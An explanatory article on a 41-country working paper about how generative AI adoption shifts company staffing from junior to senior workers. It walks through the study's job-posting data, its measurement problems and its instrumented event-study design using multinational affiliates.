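# AI adoption and the shift from junior to senior jobs: the Stanford and King's College London study of 41 countries

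## What the study asked and what it reported

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reports, using data on 41 countries, that junior workers become a smaller share of companies' staff when those companies start to use generative AI, software that produces text, computer code or images on request. It attributes most of this shift to growth in the number of senior workers and less of it to the loss of junior jobs.

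Chandar and Klein Teeselink study labor demand, meaning how many workers of each kind employers want at a given level of pay. A new technology can raise a company's demand for some workers and lower it for others. For example, an accounting firm whose software now drafts the routine reports that trainees used to write may want fewer trainees. It may also want additional experienced accountants to check the drafts and serve the clients that cheaper reports bring in. The firm's total staff numbers would not show this shift if it lost ten trainees and gained ten experienced accountants. So they ask which workers a company wants more of, and which it wants fewer of, when it adopts generative AI.

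The researchers also built a model that splits AI's effect on demand for workers into two parts. The productivity effect is the change in demand for all workers when a company produces more cheaply or expands. The other part is the change in task content, the set of tasks a company gives to each type of worker. This set shrinks when AI takes over some tasks and grows when new ones appear.

### The authors, the data and the headline estimates

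Bharat Chandar is a labor economist and research director for AI economics and policy at Stanford University, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's profile *Bharat Chandar*. Bouke Klein Teeselink is an associate professor of economics at King's College London and chief economist at the AI Objectives Institute. He also holds a research fellowship supported by the financial-data company S&P Global, according to the University of Oxford's profile *Dr. Bouke Klein Teeselink*.

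Chandar and Klein Teeselink had both studied AI and jobs before. With two Stanford colleagues, Chandar used American payroll records to follow young workers in occupations where AI could do much of the work. The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less affected occupations. Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey compared occupations across 39 countries before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that job advertisements fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many tasks that could be automated. Unlike the new study, neither project looked at whether a particular employer had begun to use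 AI.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab released the 41-country study on 21 September 2026 as a working paper. Economists circulate working papers before peer review and revise them, sometimes for years, as comments and new data come in. For example, Chandar's payroll study first appeared in August 2025, and the gap for young workers was wider in the August 2026 revision. The estimates below come from the September 2026 version of the 41-country study and could also change.

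Chandar and Klein Teeselink analyzed a sample of 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from January 2021 to March 2026. This period includes nearly two years before ChatGPT's release and more than three years after it. The earlier data are needed to tell whether companies that later adopted AI were already changing their staff.

At companies that adopted AI, senior employment rose by 6.7% and junior employment fell by 3%, according to a Bloomberg story that Business Standard carried as *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026). The junior share, or the percentage of all workers who are junior, fell by 1.9 percentage points. Chandar and Klein Teeselink also found suggestive evidence that overall employment grew modestly.

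### The terms behind the numbers

Job postings indicate what employers are looking for, but one posting may lead to several hires or none. Employment records link each person to an employer and a job, so they show how many people are actually employed.

Hiring can fall sharply while the size of the staff barely changes. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, followed 5,414 multinational firms, some of which bought GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Among firms that adopted it early because a scheduled contract review came up, the tool cut quarterly hiring of technical workers by 29%. The number of technical workers on staff did not detectably change over the first year, because the drop in hiring, from about 55 people a quarter to about 39, was small for firms that employed 8,000 on average. Chandar and Klein Teeselink use job advertisements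 to infer which companies have adopted AI, but their headline percentages describe employment, so the 3% figure does not measure a fall in junior vacancies.

"Junior" and "senior" describe a job's place in the hierarchy. A junior role is near the bottom of a career ladder and open to people with little experience, while a senior role normally requires more. Age is only a rough substitute, since a 45-year-old who changes careers may hold a junior role and a 25-year-old may already have left one. This is one reason the 3% fall is not directly comparable with the 19% gap in the payroll study. Promotions also complicate the count because a promoted worker moves from junior to senior without anyone joining or leaving the company.

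The junior share can fall without any junior job disappearing. If a company with 29 junior and 71 senior workers hires seven more senior people and keeps everyone else, its junior share drops from 29% to about 27%.

That example also shows the difference between percent and percentage points. A move from 29% to 27% is a fall of two percentage points, but a relative fall of about 7%, because two is about 7% of 29. The 1.9 in the study is a difference between shares, in percentage points, while the 6.7 and the 3 are percent changes in numbers of workers. It therefore makes no sense to add the 1.9 to the other two figures or rank it against them.

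Much of the disagreement in this field depends on the difference between AI adoption and AI exposure, which are easy to confuse. Exposure is how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist, whether or not anyone uses it. In Singh's interview *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (2026), Klein Teeselink explained one way to measure it. Researchers list the tasks in an occupation and judge which of them AI could do in, say, half the time people now take. The fraction of tasks that qualify is the occupation's exposure score, and a company's score is the average across its employees. If 60 of a firm's 100 employees had jobs that scored 0.5 and the other 40 had jobs that scored 0.1, the firm would score 0.34.

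AI adoption is a company's use of generative AI in its work. It doesn't always match exposure, since a highly exposed firm may hold back and a barely exposed one may adopt AI eagerly. Researchers can calculate exposure for every occupation from a list of tasks, but it doesn't show why employment changed. Klein Teeselink made this point about his own British research, which found that highly exposed firms had hired less since ChatGPT appeared. He told Singh that those firms might be unsure whether they would need the workers in a few years' time, and might be holding off on hiring before they had automated anything. Studying firms that have adopted AI gives more direct evidence of what happens once a company uses it.

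The 41-country study is still some way from proving that AI adoption changes employment. A correlation means only that two things occur together, and Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, a set of slides from July, labelled the payroll findings "Correlations, not causal". The 41-country study is an attempt to estimate an effect, meaning a change that AI adoption itself brought about. That requires estimating what would have happened at the same companies had they not adopted AI, which nobody can observe directly. King's College London headlined its announcement *AI adoption linked to increase in employment globally*, and "linked" could describe either a correlation or an effect.

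### Questions that decide whether the finding holds

There is no official register of companies that use AI, so which companies count as adopters depends a good deal on how researchers measure adoption. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that about 70% of firms had adopted AI by the turn of 2026, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found evidence in the United States both of employees using chatbots their company never bought and of companies buying chatbots that few employees use. Chandar and Klein Teeselink rely on job advertisements that involve the use of generative AI, so they could count a company as a non-adopter if it uses AI heavily but never mentions it when recruiting. Such errors would usually make adopters and non-adopters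 look more alike than they are, which would hide part of any effect.

Companies that adopt AI early already differ from other firms. Raymond and Dillon found that early adopters of GitHub Copilot were larger, were hiring more workers and had a lower share of junior staff before the product existed. A simple comparison of adopters with other firms would therefore show faster growth and a lower share of juniors even if the tool had no effect. This is probably the most serious threat to a study of this kind, because the false result would closely resemble the reported one. Chandar and Klein Teeselink try to address this by comparing the foreign affiliates of AI-adopting companies, the parts that operate outside the company's home country, with similar affiliates of other companies.

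Each headline number is a point estimate, the single value that best fits the data, but a range of values around it would fit nearly as well. If the 3% fall in junior employment had a margin of error of two percentage points, the true change could plausibly be anything from a 1% fall to a 5% fall. With a margin of four points, the data would also be compatible with a small rise. (Both margins are invented for illustration.) Adoption varies from company to company, so precision depends heavily on the number of adopting companies, and even a billion advertisements cannot make up for having too few of them. The authors' wording is a useful guide to how firm the results are. They state the fall in the junior share flatly, but call the evidence for overall employment growth and for productivity gains "suggestive".

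Causes other than AI may have contributed to the same pattern. Hiring slowed even among the firms in Raymond and Dillon's sample that never adopted GitHub Copilot, where the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. Remote work could also be a cause, because the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be those that people can do from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found that, when tested separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a drop of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. A general slump in hiring would affect both AI adopters and the companies they are compared with, so another cause threatens the 41-country result only if it affected adopters more.

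Other research offers some support for the finding on junior workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), who also identify adopters from job postings, found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms after they adopted generative AI. The evidence on total employment is less consistent. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compared Danish firms with their own earlier employment trends. By late 2025, firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further behind their earlier trend than non-adopters had. That is hard to reconcile with modest growth in the 41-country sample, unless Danish firms differ from the multinationals in that sample or the two studies measure different kinds of adoption.

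## How the study identifies AI adopters and counts junior and senior workers

Comparing AI adopters with other companies requires knowing which companies use generative AI, when they started, and how many junior and senior people work at each. Data on adoption are scarce. In October 2025, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) still included the need for better data on firms' AI adoption in its list of open questions about AI and jobs.

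Chandar and Klein Teeselink get around the shortage by using job advertisements, which can indirectly show that an employer uses AI. An insurer that advertises for a claims handler to summarize case files with a chatbot probably uses chatbots already or is about to. Advertisements also include a date and usually the employer's name, and researchers can collect them in many countries without the companies' cooperation.

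### From an advertisement to an adoption date

The abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* gives this principle but not the detailed rules. Other studies that use job advertisements show what such rules must specify and how much the results depend on them.

A search for the letters "AI" can pick up unrelated words. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, searched job titles in the United States and five European countries for "AI", "GenAI", "AGI" and "artificial intelligence", and their equivalents in other languages. It left out Italy because "ai" is an ordinary Italian word for "to the" or "at the".

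Even a correct match may describe the wrong kind of AI, or no use of AI at all. One American employer in the Indeed data wanted an "AI Autonomous Truck Test Driver", but most people wouldn't call software that steers a truck generative AI. French companies wanted salespeople to sell AI products, but those salespeople may not use AI themselves. A "Physical Therapist (AI Documentation)" probably uses generative AI to write up notes on patients. A researcher looking for jobs that use generative AI therefore has to check what the worker would do with the AI.

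Researchers can also search either the job title or the full text of an advertisement for mentions of AI. Indeed Hiring Lab used titles because the body of an advertisement may mention AI for reasons unrelated to the role. It counted a type of job only if at least five advertisements in a quarter had AI in the title. By that rule, 822 types of job in the United States involved AI in the first quarter of 2026, about one in twelve, up from 159 three years earlier. The rule would miss an accountant's job that mentions a chatbot only in the description. A full-text search would find that job, but it would also include advertisements from every employer that describes itself as "an AI-driven company" in a standard closing paragraph.

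There are too many advertisements (1.25 billion) for people to read, so software has to do most of the sorting. Researchers usually validate such software by having people read a sample and comparing their judgments with the software's. A high overall score can be misleading when the advertisements of interest are rare. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 advertisements involve generative AI use, and that the software finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly picks out 1% of the other 99,000, it adds 990 false matches. The software would be right about 99% of all advertisements, but more than half of the ones it picked out would be wrong.

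The next decision is how many qualifying advertisements make a company an adopter. If one is enough, large companies are much more likely to qualify. Suppose that 2% of the advertisements from companies that use AI mention it. A company that posts 10 advertisements a year then has an 18% chance of qualifying, while one that posts 200 has a 98% chance. Large companies are also more likely to qualify by mistake. If 0.5% of the advertisements from companies that don't use AI mention it, 5% of those companies with 10 advertisements would qualify, compared with 63% of those with 200. Requiring a minimum share of a company's advertisements to mention AI would remove much of this imbalance, though it could miss a large company where only one department uses AI.

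In 2025, almost 90% of AI-related job postings came from 1% of hiring firms, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. A measure built on these postings therefore mostly identifies large employers. This matters less for a study of multinational companies than for a study of a whole economy, but it limits how far the result applies to small firms.

It is probably harder to establish when a company adopted AI than whether it did. Chandar and Klein Teeselink use an event study, which compares adopters with other companies period by period before and after adoption. A company might start using AI in January 2024 but first mention it in an advertisement in January 2025, while its junior share falls by one percentage point in each of those years. If the study dated adoption by that advertisement, it would attribute only the second point of the fall to AI. The first would look like a decline that began before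 adoption, which readers would normally take as a sign that something other than AI was causing it. Advertisements can also come too early, for example when a company recruits someone to introduce AI months before anyone there uses it.

Changes in how employers word job postings add to the problem. The share of American postings that mention generative AI more than tripled between September 2023 and September 2024, and Indeed Hiring Lab found even faster growth in other countries. Some of the companies that first mentioned it in 2024 had presumably been using it already.

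### What surveys, software records and exposure scores offer instead

The most direct alternative is to ask companies, as Statistics Denmark did in 2023 and 2024. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) linked the answers to official records on each firm and its workers. A survey can find a company whose staff use a chatbot every day but whose job advertisements never mention one. It can also separate generative AI from older kinds, such as the machine learning that banks use to detect fraud. Firms with many university graduates in science and engineering were more likely to adopt the older kinds, while generative AI was more common at firms with many graduates in other subjects. Researchers who looked for generative AI mainly in advertisements for engineers would therefore miss many companies that use it.

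The weakness of surveys is that most companies don't answer. Only 23.1% of the Danish firms responded in 2023 and 18.9% in 2024. The respondents had 90 employees on average, compared with 36 among all Danish firms of at least five people outside farming. Pulito and colleagues could correct for this by giving small firms more weight, because Danish registers cover every firm in the country, but few countries have records that good.

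Survey results also vary widely with the question and the sample. Pulito and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau estimate that 5% to 6% of American firms used AI in 2024. Smith (2026) reports in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* that the figure in a Texas survey was 40% that same year and two-thirds by May 2026. Anyone combining national surveys from 41 countries would have trouble telling real differences in adoption from differences in the questionnaires.

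Software records avoid the problem of wording, since a company either has a license or it doesn't. Raymond and Dillon could see which firms took up GitHub Copilot, and the firms in their data employ 38% of all programmers in the United States. Their measure of Copilot adoption is much more precise than any measure based on advertisements. But a firm without Copilot may use a rival product, and Copilot records don't cover what a firm's lawyers or marketing staff do with AI.

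Logs of chatbot conversations cover a much wider range of work, but it is often hard to tell which job a conversation comes from. A request to shorten a letter could come from a lawyer or a receptionist. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared such logs with a representative survey of American workers and found that too many conversations in the logs were classified as generic activities that many occupations share.

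Exposure scores don't use information about whether a company uses AI, so a firm can't change its score by boasting about AI in its advertisements. This removes one way a company's own choices could distort the comparison. However, the scores are a rather poor guide to who uses AI. Bick and colleagues found that exposure explains some of the variation in use across occupations and tasks, but far from all of it. In most occupations, fewer than half of workers used generative AI, so people with nearly the same job and the same exposure score often differ in whether they use it.

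When Pulito and colleagues checked several scores against actual AI adoption in Denmark, those that drew on assessments of AI's capabilities matched it better than those built from patents or focused on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out that this kind of research covers existing occupations, so it could miss growth in new ones that AI creates.

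Advertisements are a reasonable compromise for a study of 41 countries. They reflect actual AI use more closely than exposure scores do, and their coverage is far broader than that of any one company's software records. But they have larger errors than a good national survey, and the employment data also contain errors.

### From employment records to junior and senior workers

For the results they report, Chandar and Klein Teeselink need to know each job's employer, country and occupation, when someone held it, and whether it was junior or senior. They need the occupation because they also examine whether junior and senior workers move toward or away from AI-exposed work.

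In Denmark, official records would supply nearly all the data such a study needs. Bonin and colleagues use a Danish register that contains every wage payment, month by month. The American study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues uses records from the payroll company ADP, which cover millions of workers. No comparable register spans 41 countries, so international studies of this size often use commercial collections of online career profiles, where people list their own employers, job titles and dates.

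If the 154 million employment records come from such profiles, they will undercount workers such as cleaners and warehouse staff, who are less likely than office workers to keep profiles. This can badly distort the measured junior share but barely affect the measured change in it. For example, if an affiliate has 60 junior and 40 senior workers, and half of the juniors and 80% of the seniors have profiles, the data will include 30 juniors and 32 seniors. The junior share will appear to be 48% when it is really 60%. If the affiliate then hires four more seniors, who have profiles at the same rate, the true junior share falls by 2.3 percentage points and the measured share by 2.4. The two changes are almost equal because the proportion of each group with profiles stayed the same. They could differ much more if juniors at adopting companies became less likely to keep a profile over the period.

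Inferring seniority from a job title takes some judgment. Words such as "trainee", "assistant", "lead" and "director" suggest a level, but titles mean different things in different industries. An associate at a law firm is a qualified lawyer, while an associate in a shop may be a beginner. Many banks have vice presidents who manage nobody. A researcher can also consider how many years someone has worked or what people with the same title usually did before. In a study of 41 countries, the classifications have to be consistent across many languages, and some titles have no close equivalent elsewhere.

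Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age instead of job titles. Age is only a rough substitute for seniority, but employers can't change it by giving workers grander titles. If studies using age and studies using titles agreed, that would be stronger evidence than agreement between two studies using the same measure, because errors in the two measures have different causes.

The last step is to connect each foreign affiliate to its parent company. Suppose an American software company operates in Brazil under the name of a local firm it bought. Its job advertisements and employment records there would carry the Brazilian name, so a researcher would need ownership data to connect them to the American parent. Without that link, the affiliate could be counted as a control even though its parent has adopted AI. Mergers are another problem, because an affiliate that absorbs a competitor may double in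 size in a month, and the new staff may have a quite different mix of junior and senior roles.

A correct link still doesn't prove that the affiliate uses AI. A company's headquarters may adopt it years before its office in another country does. If a study counts every affiliate of an adopting company as an adopter from the same date, its estimate will average over offices that use AI heavily and offices that have hardly begun.

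### How errors in the data would change the result

Many companies use AI without mentioning it in job postings. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) points out that postings don't directly measure the work existing staff do. An employer that gives its current staff a chatbot has little reason to tell applicants. Other companies mention AI for show. Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that some employers may put it in job titles because candidates associate it with innovation.

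An invented example shows how both errors affect a simple comparison. Suppose that using AI lowers a company's junior share by exactly three percentage points, and that the share stays the same at companies without AI. A researcher uses advertisements to flag some companies as adopters. AI is in use at 90% of the flagged companies and 20% of the unflagged ones.

| Group | Really use AI | Average change in junior share |
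|---|---|---|
| Flagged companies | 90% | 0.9 × −3 = −2.7 points |
| Unflagged companies | 20% | 0.2 × −3 = −0.6 points |
| Difference | 70 points | −2.1 points |

The comparison recovers 2.1 of the three points, or 70% of the true difference. It misses the rest mostly because some unflagged companies also use AI, and the shortfall grows as AI spreads. If two-thirds of the unflagged companies used AI, the share found among surveyed Texas firms by May 2026, the comparison would recover only 23%. That figure is probably too low, since many companies that never mention AI in an advertisement may use it only lightly, and light use may change their staffing less. Still, an effect could seem to fade in 2025 and 2026 simply because more of the control group had started using AI.

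Chandar and Klein Teeselink go beyond a simple comparison by using an instrument, a source of variation that affects a company's staffing only by changing whether it adopts AI. With an instrument, missing some of the adoption can make the effect look too large rather than too small. Suppose the instrument raises the share of companies using AI by 20 percentage points, and using AI lowers a company's junior share by three points. The average junior share across all the companies then falls by 0.6 points. Dividing 0.6 by the rise in adoption, 0.20, gives the correct effect of three points. But if advertisements reveal only 14 of the 20 points, the calculation becomes 0.6 divided by 0.14, and the estimate comes out at 4.3 points.

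Both calculations assume that the errors are unrelated to how a company is changing its staff. That assumption is doubtful when the measure comes from hiring. An expanding company posts more job advertisements, so it has more chances to mention AI, while a company that has stopped hiring can't be flagged at all. If growing companies are more likely to count as adopters, adopters will appear to grow faster even if AI has no effect on them. A company that recruits many experienced people may also be more likely to mention AI, and the same recruitment would raise its senior headcount.

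This could explain part of the contrast with Denmark, where Bonin and colleagues identify adopters from an official survey. They found that the shortfall in employment came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent workers and resulted from reduced hiring. Job advertisements are least likely to reveal AI adoption at small companies that cut hiring after adopting it. Chandar and Klein Teeselink may reduce this problem by measuring the outcome in foreign affiliates, provided the advertisements that identify a company as an adopter come mostly from other parts of the company.

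Late updates to online profiles would matter most near the end of the data, in March 2026. People often add a new job some months after starting it, so recent hires would be missing and employment would seem to dip at every company. Comparing adopters with other companies removes most of this dip, but some would remain if adopters had hired more people. Workers who lose a job may also leave the old entry up until they find another, which would hide some recent losses of junior jobs and make the measured fall in junior employment smaller than the true one.

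Title inflation, where employers give workers more senior titles for the same work, is more worrying because it produces the same pattern as the study's main result. If a company with 100 junior and 45 senior workers adds "senior" to the titles of three juniors, its junior employment falls by 3%, its senior employment rises by 6.7%, and its junior share drops by about two percentage points. All three changes are close to the study's headline figures, though nobody has joined, left or changed what they do.

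Retitling has a large effect in the example only because juniors outnumber seniors by more than two to one. In a company with 29 juniors and 71 seniors, retitling 3% of the juniors would raise senior employment by only 1.2%. Retitling also leaves the total number of workers unchanged, whereas Chandar and Klein Teeselink find suggestive evidence that total employment grew. Retitling could bias the comparison only if adopters retitled workers more often than the control affiliates did, which could happen if AI prompts companies to reorganize their job grades. A researcher could test for this by following individual workers and counting how many of the additional seniors came from outside the company.

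## How the study separates the effect of AI from other causes

Companies choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do were often growing faster already, so even perfect records of which companies use it wouldn't be enough to isolate its effect. Revelio Labs, a company that analyzes workforce data, compared American businesses that had adopted AI with those that hadn't. According to International Business Times' *AI Is Creating More Jobs For Experienced Workers* (2026), the adopters had 27% greater headcount growth from late 2022 onward. Their senior employment grew by 31% and their junior employment by 6%.

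These figures can't show how much of the growth AI caused. A company that has just won several large contracts may buy AI software and hire experienced people to deliver the work, but it would have needed those people even without the software. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives in four countries and found that younger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI. Such firms probably tend to grow faster even without AI.

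One remedy is to compare each company with its own past, as Bonin and colleagues do in Denmark, where adopters are larger than other firms and employ more people in AI-exposed occupations. This removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, but not the effect of other changes that coincide with adoption. For example, a new chief executive might buy chatbot licenses and recruit a dozen experienced managers in the same quarter, and the company's earlier record wouldn't show whether one decision led to the other.

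### Why the study looks at foreign affiliates

Chandar and Klein Teeselink rely on the fact that a multinational company's headquarters can change the tools its staff use in other countries. Suppose a German engineering company has an office in São Paulo. If the office starts using AI because its own business is booming, the effects of the two are very hard to separate. But if it starts because headquarters in Stuttgart bought software for the whole group, the timing has much less to do with business in Brazil.

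A researcher can then compare the office with another foreign-owned office in São Paulo whose parent company hasn't adopted AI. Both offices face the same labor laws and local economy. If hiring slumps across Brazil, it should slump at both, and the difference between them will stay about the same.

The abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* describes the control affiliates as "comparable" but does not list the characteristics they share with the adopters' affiliates. In such studies, researchers usually look for controls in the same country and industry, with a similar number of workers. Controls should also start with a similar share of junior staff, because an office where 60% of the staff are junior can lose far more juniors than one where 10% are.

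### How an instrument works

Comparing similar affiliates doesn't fully isolate the effect of AI, because only some of the adopters' affiliates will use it, and the managers of each office may have some say in whether theirs does. The study therefore also uses an instrument.

The abstract calls the event study "instrumented" but doesn't name the instrument. The focus on foreign affiliates suggests the instrument is the parent company's adoption of AI outside the affiliate's country. It could also be something that predicts the parent's adoption, such as how many of its employees worked in AI-exposed occupations before ChatGPT. Either way, the push to adopt AI would come from outside the affiliate, and the estimate would depend on much the same conditions.

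An invented example, with the parent's adoption as the instrument, shows the calculation:

| | Parent adopted AI | Control affiliates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates using AI | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Average change in junior share | −1.07 points | −0.50 points | −0.57 points |

The 0.57 points is an average over all the affiliates of adopting parents, but only 30% of them use AI because of the parent. Half don't use AI at all, and 20% would have used it anyway. If the parent's adoption affects staffing only through the affiliate's use of AI, that 30% must account for the entire difference, so the average effect on them is 0.57 divided by 0.30, or 1.9 points.

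Economists call this ratio a Wald estimate. The example reproduces the study's headline figure of 1.9 points, but the 30 and the 0.57 are made up. If the published figure is also a ratio of this kind, as the word "instrumented" implies, the junior share at an average affiliate of an adopting company fell by less than 1.9 points.

Raymond and Dillon use as their instrument the date on which a firm's existing contract with GitHub, a platform for storing and managing code, came up for review. Buying new software in a large firm requires lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers to agree, and a scheduled review brings them together anyway. A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted GitHub Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. Across all reviewed firms, technical hiring slowed only from about 55 people a quarter to about 51, because the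 review didn't change most firms' decisions. For firms that adopted because of the review, the estimated drop was much larger, to 39.

That instrument is unusually convincing because firms had set their review dates before the product existed. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used firms' historical links with the universities they recruit from. A firm that has long hired from a university that later became strong in AI can find people with AI skills more easily. But it may also get better programmers of every other kind, which could change its staffing without any AI. A parent company's decision to adopt AI has a similar weakness, because some of the business reasons for it may also affect the company's offices abroad.

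### The event study and its equations

In the event study, "quarter zero" is the quarter in which a parent company adopted AI, so it could fall in early 2023 for one parent and mid-2025 for another. The researcher then measures how much the parents' affiliates differ from the controls in each quarter before and after adoption.

The equations below are a textbook version of an instrumented event study, and the paper's own may differ from them. One equation estimates how much a parent's adoption raises AI use at its affiliates:

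$$A_{it} = a_i + c_{gt} + \sum_{k \neq -1} \pi_k Z_{it}^{k} + u_{it}$$

The other estimates how much the junior share changes at the same affiliates:

$$S_{it} = b_i + d_{gt} + \sum_{k \neq -1} \rho_k Z_{it}^{k} + e_{it}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $i$, $t$ | An affiliate and a quarter |
| $A_{it}$ | 1 if the affiliate uses AI in that quarter, otherwise 0 |
| $S_{it}$ | The affiliate's junior share, in percent |
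| $Z_{it}^{k}$ | 1 if the parent adopted AI exactly $k$ quarters earlier, otherwise 0. A negative $k$ means that adoption is still to come. For controls it is always 0 |
| $a_i$, $b_i$ | The affiliate's own usual level of AI use and junior share |
| $c_{gt}$, $d_{gt}$ | Changes in quarter $t$ common to every affiliate in comparison group $g$, such as foreign-owned engineering offices in Brazil |
| $\pi_k$ | The difference in AI use between adopters' affiliates and controls, $k$ quarters after the parent's adoption |
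| $\rho_k$ | The same difference for the junior share |
| $u_{it}$, $e_{it}$ | Everything the other terms leave out |

Both sums skip $k = -1$, the last quarter before the parent adopts, so each estimate is a change since that quarter. For quarters after adoption, the effect of AI use on the junior share is

$$\beta_k = \frac{\rho_k}{\pi_k}$$

In the invented example, $\pi_k$ is 0.30, $\rho_k$ is −0.57 and $\beta_k$ is −1.9.

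The terms $a_i$ and $b_i$ keep an office that has always employed few juniors from counting as evidence about AI. The terms $c_{gt}$ and $d_{gt}$ do the same for a downturn that affects the whole comparison group. The remainder is the difference between the change at adopters' affiliates and the change at similar affiliates in the same quarter.

The ratio treats an affiliate that started using AI last month the same as one that started two years ago. If AI changes staffing gradually and more affiliates keep adopting it, $\beta_k$ will probably understate the eventual effect because it mixes recent adopters with experienced users.

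### Whether AI spreads from parents to affiliates

The calculation works only if a parent's adoption substantially affects its affiliates' AI use. If it raised AI use by three percentage points instead of 30, the researcher would divide by 0.03, and an error of 0.1 points in the junior share would become an error of more than three points in the result. The F statistic for the first equation measures how clearly the instrument predicts adoption, and a traditional rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10.

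There is good evidence that AI spreads within multinationals, although it concerns an older kind of AI. *AI Diffusion Within Multinationals* (Calvino, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides with preliminary results, tracks the use of machine learning at 30,000 multinationals in 30 countries from 2016 to 2022. These companies typically tried it at a few sites, then extended it to some of the others over the following years.

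National borders made little difference to how AI spread within companies. When one site of a company adopted AI early, another site was 44 percentage points more likely to adopt it if it was in the same country and 38 points more likely if it was abroad. A shared cause, such as an ambitious chief executive, could explain part of this pattern. Calvino and colleagues therefore used their own instrument, the number of AI research institutions within 50 kilometers of the early site. The estimates rose to about 74 points in the same country and 71 abroad, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

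Research institutions cluster in big university cities, so Calvino and colleagues also checked whether nearby research of any kind predicted a site's AI adoption. Veterinary research didn't predict adoption once they accounted for AI research, which makes it more likely that the AI research itself mattered.

Generative AI may well spread faster than machine learning did. A system that predicts faults in one factory's machines may need that factory's data and specialists to build it, whereas a headquarters can buy chatbot access for every office on the same day. But employees can use chatbots without waiting for headquarters. If most affiliates of non-adopting parents have started using AI on their own, a parent's decision has less effect on whether its affiliates use AI, which weakens the instrument. This is probably a bigger problem in 2026 than in 2023.

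Job postings have an advantage here because, as *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) points out, they tend to reflect a firm's official policy, which is the part of AI adoption that a parent company is most able to pass on to its subsidiaries.

### Whether the affiliates were already changing

The event study also assumes that the junior share would have changed in the same way in both groups of affiliates if no parent had adopted AI. Nobody can observe this directly, but the quarters before adoption allow a partial test. If the groups were moving together, the estimates of $\rho_k$ for those quarters should be close to zero. The data start in January 2021, so they cover two years before adoption for a parent that adopted in January 2023, and more for later adopters.

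Passing this test is reassuring, but the test can miss a small drift that changes the estimate a great deal. Suppose that in the invented example, the junior share had been falling 0.1 points a year faster at the adopters' affiliates than at the controls since before adoption. That would be hard to see in two years of data. Over the next three years, it would account for 0.3 of the 0.57 points, leaving 0.27 for AI. Dividing 0.27 by 0.30 gives a true effect of 0.9 points, but the researcher would report 1.9 because the instrumental-variable calculation divides the whole 0.57 points, including the drift, by 0.30.

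Raymond and Dillon could run a stronger test because GitHub customers had contract reviews before Copilot existed. Raymond and Dillon checked whether those earlier reviews affected technical hiring and found no effect. A parent company's adoption of AI has no earlier version to test. The nearest substitute might be to check whether the junior share at affiliates also fell when headquarters introduced earlier software across the group, such as a new accounting system.

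### Other ways a parent can affect its affiliates

The assumption that a parent company affects its affiliates' staffing only through AI is the hardest condition to defend. Parents also set budgets and appoint senior managers, and many decide which office does which work. Using a parent in another country removes local causes from the comparison, but not causes that reach the affiliate through the parent.

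Changes in the whole corporate group's performance are probably the most serious of these, because they could produce the growth in senior employment that makes up most of the study's result. *Exchange Rate Transmission through Multinational Firms* (Kim, Ni and colleagues, 2026) examines Japanese companies when the yen fell sharply in 2021 and 2022. Foreign affiliates that were more exposed to the exchange rate expanded their activity and earned higher profits. Their parent companies in Japan also shifted employment toward offices that handle sales and purchasing. These changes were unrelated to AI and happened within the period the 41-country study covers.

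A researcher can account for currency movements by choosing controls whose parents have the same home country as the adopting parent. That doesn't help if the adopting parent is doing better than its competitors. A successful company may adopt AI in the same year that it opens a new line of business abroad, staffed by experienced people. The event study would reveal this only if the expansion began before the company adopted AI.

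Group-wide restructuring raises a similar problem for junior jobs. A parent company that wants to cut costs might buy AI tools and freeze graduate recruitment in every country, so even an affiliate that never used the tools would lose juniors. Raymond and Dillon checked for this by looking at jobs where AI should make little difference. They found that contract reviews had no effect on the hiring of non-technical professionals such as accountants, which is hard to explain if the reviews were just occasions for general hiring freezes. Their results were also similar when they allowed for different trends by industry and firm size.

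*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* also reports in its abstract that senior employment shifted toward AI-exposed occupations, while the point estimates for juniors suggest a shift away from them. A general expansion or cost-cutting drive would be unlikely to move the two groups in opposite directions like this. However, the evidence on juniors is weaker, and a parent company that was building up its software business for other reasons might also hire senior people in exposed occupations.

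Relocation is a subtler problem because AI may be its real cause. Suppose that the Stuttgart headquarters uses AI to produce reports for the whole group and moves 20 junior jobs there from São Paulo. Junior employment falls at the São Paulo affiliate but not in the company as a whole. A study of only foreign affiliates would count the loss in Brazil and miss the gain in Germany. If the jobs moved to an affiliate in Poland instead, the average across affiliates would include the gain there, which would offset at least some of the loss.

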